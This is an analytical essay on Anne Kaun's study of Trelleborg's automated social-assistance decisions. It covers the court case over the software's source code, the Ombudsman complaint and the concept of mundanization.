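# Anne Kaun's "Suing the algorithm": access to Trelleborg's welfare automation and the idea of mundanization

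## What did Trelleborg automate, and why did it draw scrutiny?

In 2017, Trelleborg, a municipality of about 46,000 people on Sweden's southern coast, began to let software decide some applications for social assistance. *Suing the algorithm* (2021), by Anne Kaun, a media scholar at Södertörn University in Stockholm, examines two disputes over this system. A radio journalist went to court for the software's source code, its human-readable instructions, and won. A trade union economist asked how the software reached its decisions and later complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Swedish authorities. Kaun treats both disputes as instances of mundanization, the way people make a complex technology ordinary by stressing some of its aspects and ignoring others (*Information, Communication & Society* 25(14), 2046–2062).

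Social assistance (ekonomiskt bistånd) is the last safety net of the Swedish welfare state. Municipalities pay it to households that cannot otherwise afford basics such as rent, food and clothing, and they expect recipients to do what they can to support themselves, including looking for work. Recipients apply again every month, so caseworkers keep collecting much the same figures from the same households. In *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("Technology is the easy part"), the social work researcher Lupita Svensson (2019) observed that the rules had grown so detailed that some municipalities staffed the work with finance assistants instead of trained social workers. Repetitive work with orderly data is also the easiest to automate.

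Before automating social assistance, Trelleborg moved it from the municipality's social services office to its labour market department. It opened online applications in 2015 and introduced decision software in early 2017. This combination became known as the Trelleborg model. Speaking to a business school audience, Eleonore Schlyter (2018, *Handling welfare support with RPA*) presented the model as a choice to focus on self-sufficiency rather than the right to support. In its own account in the OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation*, the municipality says that technology "was not the focus of change".

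### One application, step by step

The closest description of the process comes from *Digital Discretion* (2022), by the digital government researchers Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen. They interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers in Trelleborg between 2017 and 2019 and tried the online form themselves. They interviewed no applicants, so their account describes the process from inside the municipality.

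To apply, a resident logged in with an electronic ID and entered the household's members, income, and expenses such as rent, medicine and childcare. For the first few years the municipality asked for no proof and checked about one application in ten at random. In May 2019 it began requiring certain documents with new applications. After an application was submitted, the platform offered an appointment, usually for the next day, with a caseworker who specialised in the labour market. The caseworker asked whether the applicant had registered as unemployed, had applied for jobs and had a CV, and the two drew up an activity plan.

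A caseworker handled the first application, and software processed the monthly renewals, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020). When a resident renewed online, the program compared their income and expenses with the previous month's. It also fetched tax and income statements and student loan records from a shared service that gathers data from seven agencies. If the household's situation had changed significantly, the program passed the application to a caseworker. Otherwise, it applied its rules and issued a decision.

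A manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that staff had filmed a caseworker at work and programmers had turned the film into instructions for the software. The software logged into the municipality's case management system as a caseworker would, copied the figures from the form and moved them to a spreadsheet for checking against other agencies' records. It also checked for a working activity plan. The resident then got a text message and an email, and could read the decision online and appeal against it. Refusals were harder to automate than approvals. In October 2018 the same manager said that the municipality still needed to be clearer about its reasons for refusals and about how the robot made decisions.

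In *Sweden*, a chapter of AlgorithmWatch's 2019 report on automation in Europe, Kaun and Velkova wrote that the system checked and decided new applications. In her 2021 article, however, Kaun wrote that a caseworker handled the first application, which matches what the municipality told AlgorithmWatch.

Trelleborg used robotic process automation, software that carries out the clerical steps a caseworker would otherwise do on screen and follows only the rules its programmers gave it. It did not use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of starting with fixed rules. Svensson sees the software's reliance on rules as both its strength and its limit, because it always follows them but can do nothing in a case they don't cover. The program therefore needed to pass difficult cases to a caseworker. In principle, anyone with the rules and the applicant's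 data could retrace a decision by hand.

### How much did the software decide?

Kaun's article describes the decisions as fully automated. The available counts come mostly from the municipality itself, and they give a more mixed picture.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schlyter | Benefit calculated by software, monthly range, January–August | 63–79% |
| Schlyter | Decision and payment by software, same months | 26–37% |
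| Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, from municipal reports | Online applications that software handled at least in part | 85% |
| Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, from municipal reports | Online applications that software handled entirely | 30% |
| AlgorithmWatch | Renewals that software handled, early 2020 | about one in three |

The figures are calculated on different bases but are roughly consistent. Software did the calculations in most cases and made the decision in about a third, while caseworkers decided the rest.

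Whether even that third was "fully" automated depends on where a decision begins. One manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that the meeting between applicant and caseworker should count as an important part of the decision. Schlyter similarly told AlgorithmWatch that someone always makes an individual assessment, because a caseworker meets every new applicant and a human checks any new circumstances. Yet the municipality had called the software "an objective decision-maker" in a 2017 report. If a household's circumstances stayed the same, the program could approve another payment months after the caseworker's judgement, and no official looked at that month's application. "Fully automated" is a fair description of the last step in those cases, but not of the caseload as a whole.

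Trelleborg had already cut most of the waiting time before the software began to take decisions. The municipality reported to the OECD that it had reduced waits from ten days to one, and that applicants were already getting an answer within one business day in 2016. According to AlgorithmWatch, decisions that could once take two days took less than a minute after automation.

The best-known figure is the fall in the number of caseworkers processing applications from eleven to three, which Kaun and Velkova reported in 2019 and Kaun repeated in 2021. Kaun and Velkova wrote that the municipality had moved employees to other parts of the organisation against their will, and Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found that many caseworkers had turned to labour market guidance, so the figure does not mean that eight people lost their jobs. Schlyter said the main purpose was for caseworkers to spend less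 time on documents and more time meeting people.

The number of recipients also fell. In 2017, 450 people left social assistance, up from about 168 five years earlier. Kaun notes that neither the municipality nor journalists gave the software sole credit, and that they pointed to a wider programme for getting the long-term unemployed into work. Other figures support this explanation. Schlyter counted 369 people who left for work or studies in 2016 and 450 in 2017. If all these numbers measure the same thing, about 70 percent of the five-year rise came before the software decided any cases. In *Kraftsamling*, a page on the site of URBACT, a European network of cities, Trelleborg attributed its results for 2015 and 2016, about one person a day leaving support, to its work with more than 500 employers. Payments fell by 11 percent in the software's first year, from SEK 39.2 million to SEK 34.9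 million, but nobody has separated the software's effect from that of the job programme. The totals also don't show how many people the municipality turned down or how many gave up applying.

### The law as it stood

Two parts of Swedish law exposed this system to outside scrutiny. The first is the principle of public access, which dates from the Freedom of the Press Act of 1766 and gives people the right to see documents held by public authorities unless secrecy rules apply. Journalists and unions use it routinely. Lawmakers wrote it with paper in mind, and it was an open question whether a municipality's own program counts as a document.

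The other is the law on who may take a decision. State agencies such as the Tax Agency had automated some decisions for more than a decade, and a new Administrative Procedure Act gave the practice a clear legal basis from July 2018. Section 28 allows decisions to be taken by one official, by several together, or automatically. Municipalities, however, also have to follow the Local Government Act, which takes precedence. That act lets a municipal committee delegate its decisions to certain recipients, including a subcommittee, a single member or an employee of the municipality. Svensson explained that, on the most common reading, a program cannot be an employee and so cannot take these decisions.

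Sources differ on how clearly the law barred municipalities from automating decisions. Kaun and Velkova wrote that it did so explicitly, while Svensson derives the ban from an interpretation of the list of permitted recipients. AlgorithmWatch found that only Trelleborg and its lawyers thought the practice lawful, and a Trelleborg manager assured Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that it was. The municipalities' own association was less sure. It petitioned the government in 2019 to change the law, according to *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten* (Arnelid 2021), a study based on three months of fieldwork inside the association. The government appointed a committee in 2020, and the law changed in 2022.

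Until then, Trelleborg had probably exceeded its powers if its software really made decisions. Its managers therefore had a legal reason, as well as a descriptive one, to say that the software merely supported decisions a caseworker had in substance already made. On that account, Trelleborg was doing much the same as other municipalities. Svensson's inventory of all 290 found 16 that used robotic process automation for social assistance, and in the 15 besides Trelleborg, the software only prepared a proposal for a caseworker to approve.

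### The resignations in Kungsbacka

Vinnova, the state innovation agency, paid SEK 1,245,000 for a project to spread the Trelleborg model to other municipalities from December 2016 to April 2018, according to its *Implementation of the Trelleborg model*. Fourteen municipalities joined. Nine finished, by Svensson's count, and only a couple of them introduced automated decisions during the project.

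The sharpest reaction came in Kungsbacka, a town some 300 kilometres north of Trelleborg. When it introduced the model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest and most never came back, AlgorithmWatch reported. The local union representative, Inger Grahn, said that the automated part of the model might be illegal. She also objected that the reorganisation moved social assistance away from social services, so caseworkers focused on getting people into work could miss other problems in a family, such as the welfare of children. Arnelid links the resignations more directly to the news that the town would automate, and cites a social worker who told Swedish Radio that she found it hard to believe a robot could make individual assessments. But Kungsbacka had still not introduced full automation in early 2020, so the social workers who left were objecting to the reorganisation and to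 planned automation they had not experienced in their own office.

Their worry about the reorganisation turned out to be well founded. After complaints from residents, the Health and Social Care Inspectorate (IVO) examined thirteen of Kungsbacka's case files. Six contained no investigation of the applicant's needs, and four more contained an outdated one (IVO, 2020). Officials had not considered the children's needs in any of the six households with children. A unit manager told the inspectors that applicants did not usually meet the caseworker who decided their case. They met a labour market officer, who did not look into family or living conditions.

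These findings concern how people organised the work in Kungsbacka, with or without software, but they are also relevant to Trelleborg's defence. Trelleborg's managers relied on the meeting with a caseworker to supply the individual judgement that the program lacked, and a meeting that covers only job prospects cannot supply all of it.

### Kaun's survey of public agencies

Kaun had interviewed staff in Trelleborg by October 2018. In their chapter the following year, she and Julia Velkova complained that the municipality had not explicitly told applicants about the automation. In November 2019, Kaun and a colleague, Gabriela Taranu, sent freedom of information requests to 321 government agencies. *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (Kaun 2020) reproduces the request, which covered all automated decisions that directly affected a person and were based on that person's data,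 including robotic process automation.

Of the 321 agencies, 213 replied, 84 did not answer in time, and the researchers could not reach 24. Only 15 of those that replied, about 7 percent, reported any automated decision-making. The survey covered government agencies, not municipalities, so it cannot show how unusual Trelleborg was among its peers. Svensson's inventory is the better guide to that.

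In *Sweden*, their chapter on the results, Kaun and Taranu (2020) also noted some confusion over what the term "automated decision-making" covers. The researchers received several questions about its definition. Some respondents counted only robotic process automation, while others listed the algorithms in the social media tools they used to communicate with the public.

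## What happened when a journalist and a union asked to see inside the system?

Only one of the two disputes in Kaun's "Suing the algorithm" was a lawsuit. Fredrik Ramel (Freddi in some accounts), a journalist at Swedish public radio, went to court after Trelleborg refused to give him the software's source code. Simon Vinge is chief economist of Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union whose members include social workers. He complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who can criticise an authority but cannot penalise it. Kaun concedes in a note that such a complaint is not formally litigation.

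In a 2020 talk, Kaun said that the journalist wanted the source code, while the union wanted "meaningful information", specified as a decision tree and a screenshot of the interface. Vinge asked first, in June 2018, but Ramel got his answer sooner.

### Ramel's appeal

In the autumn of 2019, Ramel tried several times to get the code from the municipality, without success. He then approached the Danish company that had written the software, which sent him back to Trelleborg because the municipality owned the software. He made a formal request under the principle of public access in the Freedom of the Press Act, and the municipality refused.

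According to AlgorithmWatch, Trelleborg told Ramel that the code was not an official document and also argued that it was a trade secret. If the code was not an official document, the public had no right to see it, whatever it contained. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, a book of essays on AI in public administration, summarise the test for an official document: an authority must hold the document and must have received or compiled it. Code that a supplier had delivered to Trelleborg meets that test fairly easily, as long as a computer file counts as a document. An authority can claim a trade secret even for an official document, but the claim then depends on whose business the release would damage.

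In Sweden, appeals of this kind go straight to an administrative court of appeal, so this was the first time a court had looked at Ramel's request. The court in Gothenburg ruled for him on 21 February 2020. In the passage Kaun quotes, the judges reasoned that the supplier had developed the software for the municipality's specific needs, that the municipality now owned it, and that no company still held it as a licensed product for commercial use. They also found that giving Ramel the code would harm no individuals.

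The point about ownership limits how far the ruling reaches. A supplier that licenses a program keeps the rights to it and sells permission to use it to many customers. If one of those customers had to release the code, a competitor could get it by requesting it. The supplier would then have a real commercial interest to protect, and a municipality could make Trelleborg's trade secret argument with more force. The judges did not decide whether licensed code is secret, because they did not need to. They also did not have to consider a municipality that uses a program on a supplier's servers and has never held the source code. Such a municipality may have no document to release.

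In *Sueing the Algorithm*, a 2020 conference abstract, Kaun wrote that the court had fully included the source code in the principle of public access. That is accurate for Trelleborg's code but too broad as a general rule for public software, and one appeal court's ruling does not bind the others. In *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom den offentliga förvaltningen*, a law thesis at Lund University, Myrenius (2020) examined three possible routes to an authority's algorithms: the principle of public access, a party's right to see the material in their own case, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Myrenius concluded that existing law does not guarantee access in every case.

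### What the code showed

Ramel received the code after the ruling, and other journalists soon asked for it too. J++, a data journalism group, carried out an inquiry for AlgorithmWatch and the Swedish weekly *Dagens Samhälle*, and its *Algorithm investigations* (2020) lists the resulting articles.

The code ran to 136,000 lines in 127 XML files, according to AlgorithmWatch. XML is a text format that wraps each piece of information in labels, which makes files long. The decision tree Kaun reproduces is a screenshot from UiPath, a commercial tool for building automated processes as flow charts. UiPath saves these charts in a form of XML that also records their on-screen layout and other details. If the 127 files came from UiPath, the program probably had far fewer rules than lines. In that case, the municipality would also have owned only the instructions written for it, not the tool that carried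 them out.

Some of the files seemed to hold older rules that the program no longer used. The code also exchanged information with other software, so a reader could not follow a case from start to finish in these files alone. AlgorithmWatch wrote that nobody could understand the rules with any certainty without the data the program worked on. A reader could begin to sketch a general decision tree with a good deal of effort.

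AlgorithmWatch concluded that the system remained a black box unless the municipality explained it. The term usually refers to machine learning systems, whose own developers may be unable to explain a particular result. Trelleborg's system followed fixed rules, but nobody had told the journalists which files were in use or what the connected programs did. A few pages of documentation from the developers might have cleared up much of this.

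### The names in the files

The files also contained the names and identity numbers of about 250 people. According to AlgorithmWatch, they were apparently residents who had been in contact with the municipality about welfare, and their details seemed to have been in the code since 2017. Kaun adds that the material included information about elderly care at home. That is a different service from social assistance, so some of the 250 may never have applied for the payments the software handled.

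Kaun traces the leak to the request from *Dagens Samhälle*. Trelleborg forwarded that request to the Danish company, which delivered the code, and nobody checked it for sensitive details before the journalists received it. It is less clear whether Ramel's copy contained the same names. Subcontractors who worked on the code could also see the names, as could anyone else who requested the code before the municipality removed them.

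This is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that release would harm no individuals. One possible explanation is that Swedish secrecy law uses the word *enskild* for any private party, including a company. If the judges used that word, they may have been thinking mainly of the supplier. Trelleborg's arguments, as AlgorithmWatch reported them, concerned trade secrets and the status of the code, and did not mention residents' privacy. The principle of public access did not require Trelleborg to hand over the names, because an authority is supposed to check a document and remove whatever the secrecy rules protect before releasing it.

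Trelleborg began to investigate why the code contained personal data and why nobody had screened it. According to a *Dagens Samhälle* headline that J++ lists, the municipality reported the leak. There is no known decision on the leak from the Swedish data protection authority.

### Vinge's request for an explanation

In June 2018 Vinge asked Trelleborg how the algorithm made decisions, and he then met with the municipality several times to discuss what would count as meaningful information about such a system. Staff showed him a short film about the automation. He then asked for screenshots of the interface caseworkers used to handle applications. After waiting almost a year for an answer, he complained to the Ombudsman about the delay and the municipality's inability to explain how the software reached its decisions.

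The background section of Kaun's article dates the complaint to 2018, but this appears to be a mistake. According to her more detailed account later in the article, Vinge made his request in June 2018 and waited most of a year before he complained. Her conference abstract dates the complaint to 2019, and AlgorithmWatch dates it to September 2019. The Ombudsman's case number, 6783-2019, confirms the year.

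After the complaint, Trelleborg sent Vinge some screenshots and a flow chart. Kaun reproduces one screenshot, the UiPath decision tree, which shows the process as a developer would see it. Vinge had asked for what a caseworker sees. The municipality maintained that it had supplied everything he requested. Vinge told AlgorithmWatch that he still did not know which parameters led to a refusal. He also said that nobody knew what an authority had to share or when a person had received enough to understand an automated decision.

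Four months after Vinge's first request, a manager admitted to Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that refusals needed clearer reasons. The municipality may have struggled to give Vinge an explanation partly because it had not yet worked one out for its applicants.

Vinge had a weaker legal basis for his request than Ramel. The phrase "meaningful information" comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which in certain cases entitles people to learn the logic behind an automated decision and its expected consequences for them. Vinge's complaint cited a 2018 Swedish government inquiry into the law on digital administration that used similar wording. But the right in Article 15 belongs to the person whose data an authority processes, and the union was asking about the system in general. Anyone can use the principle of public access, but it mainly covers existing documents, so the union could not use it to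 demand a plain explanation of the software if nobody in Trelleborg had written one. Vinge therefore had a stronger case about the delay than about the quality of the answer.

Article 15 requires an explanation of the logic at least where a decision is based solely on automated processing, so it also mattered whether the software made decisions or only supported them. The managers' defence that a caseworker had in substance made each decision could have weakened an applicant's claim to an explanation.

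### The Ombudsman's decision

Kaun's article covers the complaint up to the autumn of 2020, when the union had still heard nothing. The Ombudsman issued its decision in June 2021. According to Akademikerförbundet SSR's *En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande i kommuner och regioner* (2021), a consultation response signed by Vinge and the union's chair, Heike Erkers, the Ombudsman upheld the union's criticism of how Trelleborg had handled the matter. The union also wrote that the municipality had broken off contact after the first round of talks.

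The union gained little from winning. It wrote that the process had taken several years but had neither given it more insight into the municipality's system nor led the state to propose better regulation. According to the union, the Ombudsman criticised how the request was handled. That criticism does not answer Vinge's original question of how much an authority must explain about an automated decision.

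The union was responding to the proposal that later allowed municipalities to delegate decisions to software. It supported automation in principle, saying its members spent too much time on administration, but rejected the proposal unless lawmakers added transparency rules. It argued that automation had reduced actual insight into Trelleborg's administration. The union's experience is good evidence that an outsider could not get a clear answer, but it is harder to tell whether insight had fallen, because the union did not compare its experience with how well the municipality used to explain decisions that caseworkers made by hand.

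The Ombudsman (JO) commented on the same proposal, asking for a fuller discussion of which kinds of case suit automated decisions. It also expected the government to take account of what the 2018 inquiry had proposed about public insight. Vinge had based his complaint on that inquiry, so the Ombudsman and the union had similar views on the need for clearer rules.

### What code can show and an explanation cannot

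Vinge wrote to AlgorithmWatch that having the code did not change anything. He was largely right as far as his own question went, which was what made the program refuse an application. Journalists with all 127 files could not answer it with certainty, and a resident with no training in programming could not have answered it at all. Vinge and Fjaestad later argued more generally that public education about technology is welcome but cannot replace explanations that people understand, because taking part in a democracy should not require technical expertise.

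They go further and argue that when authorities translate rules into code, they abandon the principle of public access in practice. The Trelleborg case only partly supports this. Ramel used the principle to obtain the whole program over the municipality's objections. But he and the journalists who followed him had no explanation of what they had received, and the principle did not entitle them to one.

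The code was more useful as a check on the municipality than Vinge allowed. Journalists discovered the leak by reading the files. The municipality had apparently left residents' identity numbers in its software for about three years. A film or flow chart would not have revealed this, because whoever makes one chooses what to include and will leave out mistakes they don't know about.

In 2021, the union Akademikerförbundet SSR asked how anyone could be sure that a program's code does what the authority says it does. It noted that in other fields, outside auditors or certifiers check complex systems. An auditor would need the code, so the union's remedy for poor explanations depends on the kind of access that Ramel won. However, an auditor could have that access without the public seeing every file.

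The union also said that a usable explanation should name the legal provision behind the decision, the values that settled it and the sources of the data, and should tell people how to appeal or ask for a human to handle the case. Trelleborg released little of this. A flow chart can show the order in which the program checks things, but it need not show the figures that lead to a refusal. The code probably contains fixed thresholds, but not the rent or income that a particular household reported.

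Some items on the union's list concern a single decision, but neither Ramel nor Vinge had applied for social assistance. An applicant the program had refused could have asked which figure decided the case and compared the answer with their own papers. They could have done this without the 136,000 lines of code, but only if the municipality gave a reason specific enough to check.

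## What does Kaun mean by mundanization, and does the argument hold?

Kaun is more interested in what people took the software to be while they argued about it than in who won the two disputes. She treats these arguments as part of mundanization, a term she borrowed from Robert Willim, an ethnologist and artist at Lund University.

### From taming to ignoring

Willim introduced the term in 2017 in response to domestication theory, which media researchers developed in the early 1990s to explain how households absorb new media. The theory is named after the taming of wild animals. A family brings home a television or a computer, works out what it is for and fits it into daily routines until it no longer seems strange. Some families reject the device.

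Willim thinks people never tame much of the technology they live with. His example in *Det smarta hemmets mundanisering* (2020) is a lamp controlled by a phone app. It depends on a wireless network and accounts with several companies, and its owner controls very little of this. The lamp becomes ordinary anyway, for two reasons that reinforce each other: designers hide the complexity behind a simple screen, and the owner gets used to the lamp and stops asking how it works. A supplier can then change the software or the terms without the owner noticing. In his audio paper *Mundania* (2019), Willim wrote that the concept "moves beyond" domestication because the technology stays unmanageable even after it becomes commonplace.

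Kaun keeps the idea that people ignore parts of a system, but she gives more weight to how they describe it. These descriptions have practical effects because officials and lawyers apply existing rules to a new technology by deciding what kind of thing it is.

This brings her closer to domestication than Willim is. In her slides from 2020, Kaun summed up the two Trelleborg disputes as a process of "domesticating" the algorithm. In *Arrival*, the opening chapter of a 2024 book, Willim keeps the two ideas apart and bases everyday life with technology on mundanization "and less so on domestication". The difference matters in Trelleborg because Ramel and Vinge wanted to understand the software and hold the municipality to account for it, which looks more like trying to tame the software than getting used to having no control.

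Willim's examples also involve technology too complex for its users to understand, whereas Kaun calls Trelleborg's program a rather simple decision tree. Mundanization still fits the case reasonably well, because Willim's idea of complexity includes complicated organisation as well as complicated machinery. The rules may have been simple, but they were contained in a large set of files from a Danish supplier and relied on data from several agencies.

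### Why Kaun needed a second concept

Kaun also uses Sheila Jasanoff's idea of sociotechnical imaginaries. Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. The vision has to be shared, and institutions have to back it and act on it in public. Trelleborg's hope that software would do the paperwork while caseworkers helped people into jobs is a good candidate. Kaun adds that such visions often take shape in pilot projects that run partly outside the usual rules, and Trelleborg automated decisions before the law clearly allowed municipalities to do so.

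Kaun finds the concept less helpful for disputes over what a technology is and does now. People can want the same future and still disagree about the program currently in use. The union, for instance, supported automation in principle but objected to how Trelleborg explained its system. Mundanization is meant to cover that kind of disagreement.

Kaun treats imaginaries as one form of mundanization, since a vision of the future is one way to make sense of something new in everyday terms. In her conclusion, however, she also writes that mundanization helps to stabilise imaginaries. Both could be true, because a vision may guide what people notice about a program, and a description that becomes common may then strengthen the vision. But Kaun does not trace this process over time in Trelleborg, so the link between the concepts remains a proposal.

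### Kaun's material

On 17 October 2018, Kaun interviewed the leader of Trelleborg's automation project and a civil servant there. She also interviewed Vinge, who shared his correspondence with the municipality and the Ombudsman. Her other sources were the court's decision, press reports, opinion pieces, an evaluation of the project to spread the Trelleborg model, and a blog post by the data journalists at J++ on how they examined the code. She compared how each party defined automated decision-making and what each definition implied.

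The two municipal interviews took place four months after Vinge's first request and about a year before Ramel asked for the code. They show how staff described the software before the disputes escalated. Finding out whether the disputes changed that description would have required another round of interviews afterwards. Kaun does not list Ramel among her interviewees, and his view of the software comes from his written request, as the court quoted it.

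### Tool, robot, code, flow chart or record

Kaun argues that whichever definition prevails can affect how much discretion caseworkers have, whether applicants can make informed choices and appeal, and what the public can find out. She describes these effects in general terms, so the consequences of each definition below are partly inferences from her material.

The project leader defined the software as decision support. In her view, social assistance depends mainly on whether the applicant is available for work, which a civil servant judges. Each case also had a formally accountable official, even when the program issued the decision. "In that sense, we do not have fully automated decisions," she told Kaun. This definition keeps caseworkers nominally in charge, but it also makes them answerable for results they may never have looked at. Applicants have a responsible official to turn to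 but a weaker claim to an explanation of the program. The public has less reason to ask about the software if the important decision happens in a meeting.

Staff had earlier thought of the software as a robot called Ernst. The civil servant recalled that a working group had found it difficult to relate to an algorithm, so on a brainstorming day they drew one together on a flip chart, taking turns to add a part. The head of administration at the time came up with the name. AlgorithmWatch reported that the municipality introduced Ernst as a digital co-worker. By October 2018 staff had dropped the name. The project leader said that there was no R2D2 walking around the corridor and that they had taught themselves to speak of "automated handling".

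However, the municipality still referred to the robot in messages to outsiders. A municipal email signature from 2019 said that robots took care of the processing while the municipality took care of the citizens. In 2020 the municipality told applicants on its website that the robot did all its tasks in the same way as a caseworker.

Caseworkers probably find it easier to accept a colleague they have drawn themselves than a program that takes over part of their job. Kaun notes that the municipality also held interviews and workshops with staff, partly to give them a feeling of participation. Citizens had no part in the development. To applicants, a robot that works just like a caseworker suggests that nothing important has changed. The two employees likewise told Kaun that people got the same service, only faster, and often did not realise that software was involved.

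But critics also found the word "robot" useful. In an opinion piece in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* in January 2020, Vinge and Erkers argued that Trelleborg's delegation rules did not cover decisions by the robot, so it was acting illegally. That argument is much weaker if the software is described as a tool that helps an official.

In Kaun's account, Ramel defined automated decision-making as source code. Under that definition, outsiders with the skills to read the code can check what the municipality runs. But applicants then depend on journalists or other experts to read it for them, and caseworkers may be unable to answer questions about rules that a supplier has written into files.

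Vinge wanted a description of the decision process and the screens that caseworkers used. The union insisted that people with no knowledge of programming should be able to understand the explanation. On this view, an applicant could use it to question a refusal, a caseworker could help them follow it, and the public could debate the rules. The union complained that the municipality, which would need to prepare the explanation, had no routine for doing so and no definition of "meaningful information".

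Kaun also lists "public record" as a definition, and attributes it to the journalists, the union and the court. But this is a legal status that can apply to code, a flow chart or a screenshot. The status creates extra work for officials, and it gives applicants the same access as everyone else but no explanation of their own case.

The parties were less consistent than Kaun's summary suggests. Ramel's request described software that the municipality used to support its decisions, which is close to the project leader's definition. The union called the system a robot when it argued that the decisions were illegal. Headlines of articles that J++ lists call it a "benefit robot" and a "social services robot", although the reporters had worked with the code. People seem to have chosen the word that suited the occasion. This supports Kaun's finding that the definitions were unstable, but it also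 means that the parties were not always defending rival definitions. Ramel, for example, could win access to the code without disputing that the software was decision support.

Kaun herself takes a position by calling the decisions "fully automated", a description the project leader rejected. If definitions affect practice as much as she argues, a researcher's choice of words is also part of the negotiation.

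### The argument in steps

Kaun does not set out her argument formally, but it can be put like this:

1. To live and work with a complex technology, people need a simplified understanding of it that stresses some aspects and ignores others.
2. Defining what the technology is and does is one way of reaching such an understanding.
3. The municipality, the journalists, the union and the court defined Trelleborg's system in different and partly conflicting ways.
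4. The definition that prevails has consequences for caseworkers, applicants and the public.
5. Therefore, the disputes over access were part of the mundanization of automated decision-making, and helped to shape what people take it to be.

How the municipality talked about the algorithm supports this argument at least as well as the disputes do. The Ernst exercise is the article's best example of people making an algorithm manageable, and it took place inside the municipality before Ramel had asked for anything. Kaun does not treat the litigation as the only cause of mundanization, although her title emphasizes it. In her 2020 conference abstract, she wrote that conflicts and negotiations "contribute to" mundanization.

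Kaun's later work focuses more on everyday office life. In *The Data Welfare State*, a 2025 book with the media scholar Anu Masso, she returns to Trelleborg in a chapter on mundanization. According to Assem Hemmat's *Book review* (2025), the chapter describes how staff make automation routine by mediating between people and systems.

The argument's weak point is the link between conflicting definitions and a technology becoming ordinary. Kaun shows that people described the system differently. To show that these disputes helped make it ordinary, she would also need evidence that one of the descriptions caught on, for example in how caseworkers later talked or what the municipality told applicants. Her account ends in the autumn of 2020, too early to include such evidence.

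A simpler explanation is that technology becomes ordinary by working reliably. *Vanishing Points*, another chapter of Willim's 2024 book, uses the example of push buttons, which often malfunctioned and confused people at first but became part of everyday life as the systems behind them grew more common and reliable. Whatever anyone called Trelleborg's software, it may likewise have become ordinary because it paid people on time every month.

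A settled definition may not be necessary. In a chapter of *Everyday Automation* (2022), edited by Pink, Berg and colleagues, Lina Rahm and Kaun study pictures of automation in the Swedish press since the 1950s. According to the caption of one older picture, there was no agreement on what automation really was, though people felt its effect every day. A newspaper caption is weak evidence, but the point is plausible.

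### Can a public dispute make something ordinary?

Kaun argues that the disputes over Trelleborg's software show mundanization while it is still under way, before the technology falls into what she calls "mundane oblivion". She is answering an objection. If mundanization means that people stop noticing how a technology works, a court case looks like the opposite, because Ramel and Vinge drew attention to software that many residents had apparently not noticed. Rahm and Kaun argue again in 2022 that conflicts over a technology's meaning make its mundanization visible.

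This answer is coherent, but it assumes that the oblivion will come. Kaun's own opening example shows that it doesn't always. In August 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that had given almost 40 percent of them lower predicted A-level results than their teachers expected. The government withdrew it and went back to the teachers' estimates. People argued about what the algorithm was and did, but it never became an ordinary way of grading. If a dispute counts as mundanization whether or not the system survives, we learn little about the outcome by calling it that.

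Willim's work suggests another interpretation. He writes that mundanization has cracks, and that people may start to question a familiar system when part of it stops working. Trelleborg's software had been deciding cases for more than two years when Ramel asked for the code. For staff, and perhaps for many residents, it may already have been routine. The disputes would then have reopened a process that was well advanced for some people and had hardly begun for others. In *Mundania* (2024), Willim asks when, and for whom, mundanization continues "despite malfunctions, frictions, and discontent". Kaun's argument would be stronger if it distinguished between these groups.

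### Did the court define anything?

Kaun includes the court among those who defined automated decision-making as a public record. But the judges were deciding whether Ramel could have the code, and the reasons Kaun quotes concern only its ownership and the harm that releasing it might do. In the quoted passage, the judges don't say what automated decision-making is, whether the program or a caseworker made the decisions, or what an applicant should be told.

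Kaun could reply that a court can change how people treat automation without a theory of it. By ordering the release, the judges treated the source code as something the public could request, and other journalists soon requested it. That practical effect supports her claim that old legal categories shape new technology. But the ruling classified the code and left open how to describe the decisions, so it fits the municipality's talk of decision support as well as the union's talk of a robot.

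By the time the Ombudsman dealt with Vinge's complaint, it had even less to do with defining automation. The criticism concerned how Trelleborg had handled his request, and an authority can also be slow and unclear when the files are on paper. Assem Hemmat similarly objects that Kaun and Masso's book allows readers to see old failures of bureaucracy as new consequences of datafication, the conversion of social life into data. The objection has some force here because it is unclear how much of Vinge's trouble came from the software.

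Assem Hemmat also objects that the book conflates automation, datafication, digitalisation and computation. The article has a similar problem, and because it is about competing definitions, it needed to define its own terms more firmly. Kaun calls datafication, including the production of big data, a precondition for automated decision-making, but Trelleborg's program applied fixed rules to application forms and official registers.

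### The missing applicants

Kaun interviewed no applicants. Her evidence that they often did not notice the automation, and that nothing really changed for them, comes from two municipal employees who had reasons to present the project well. This gap is especially serious for an argument about mundanization, because people who receive a decision every month without knowing that software made it would be the clearest case of Willim's ignored technology.

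Applicants also differ from the people in Willim's study of smart homes. He suggests that many users accept a lack of control in return for what a service offers them. Someone who needs social assistance to pay the rent can't decline the municipality's system as easily as a homeowner can decline a smart lamp. Applicants' silence could mean that the software has become ordinary to them, but it could also mean that they didn't know about it or were afraid to complain to the office that paid them.

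Kaun also argues that the definitions had effects but doesn't measure them. The only effect she can document is the release of the code, which depended largely on questions of ownership and harm. She gives no figures on whether caseworkers' discretion changed with the municipality's vocabulary, or whether applicants appealed more or less often. Researchers could investigate this by comparing Trelleborg with the 15 other municipalities in Svensson's inventory, where a caseworker approved each decision. They could ask applicants in both settings who they thought had decided their case, and check how many had challenged a refusal.

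## How has the article been received, and do later cases support it?

Kaun's article appeared online on 31 May 2021, shortly before the Ombudsman decided Vinge's complaint. In July 2024 the publisher's page showed 7,022 views and nine citations in Crossref, a registry that collects publishers' reference lists. Nine citations is few for an article with that many views, though Crossref misses many books and reports and the count is more than two years old.

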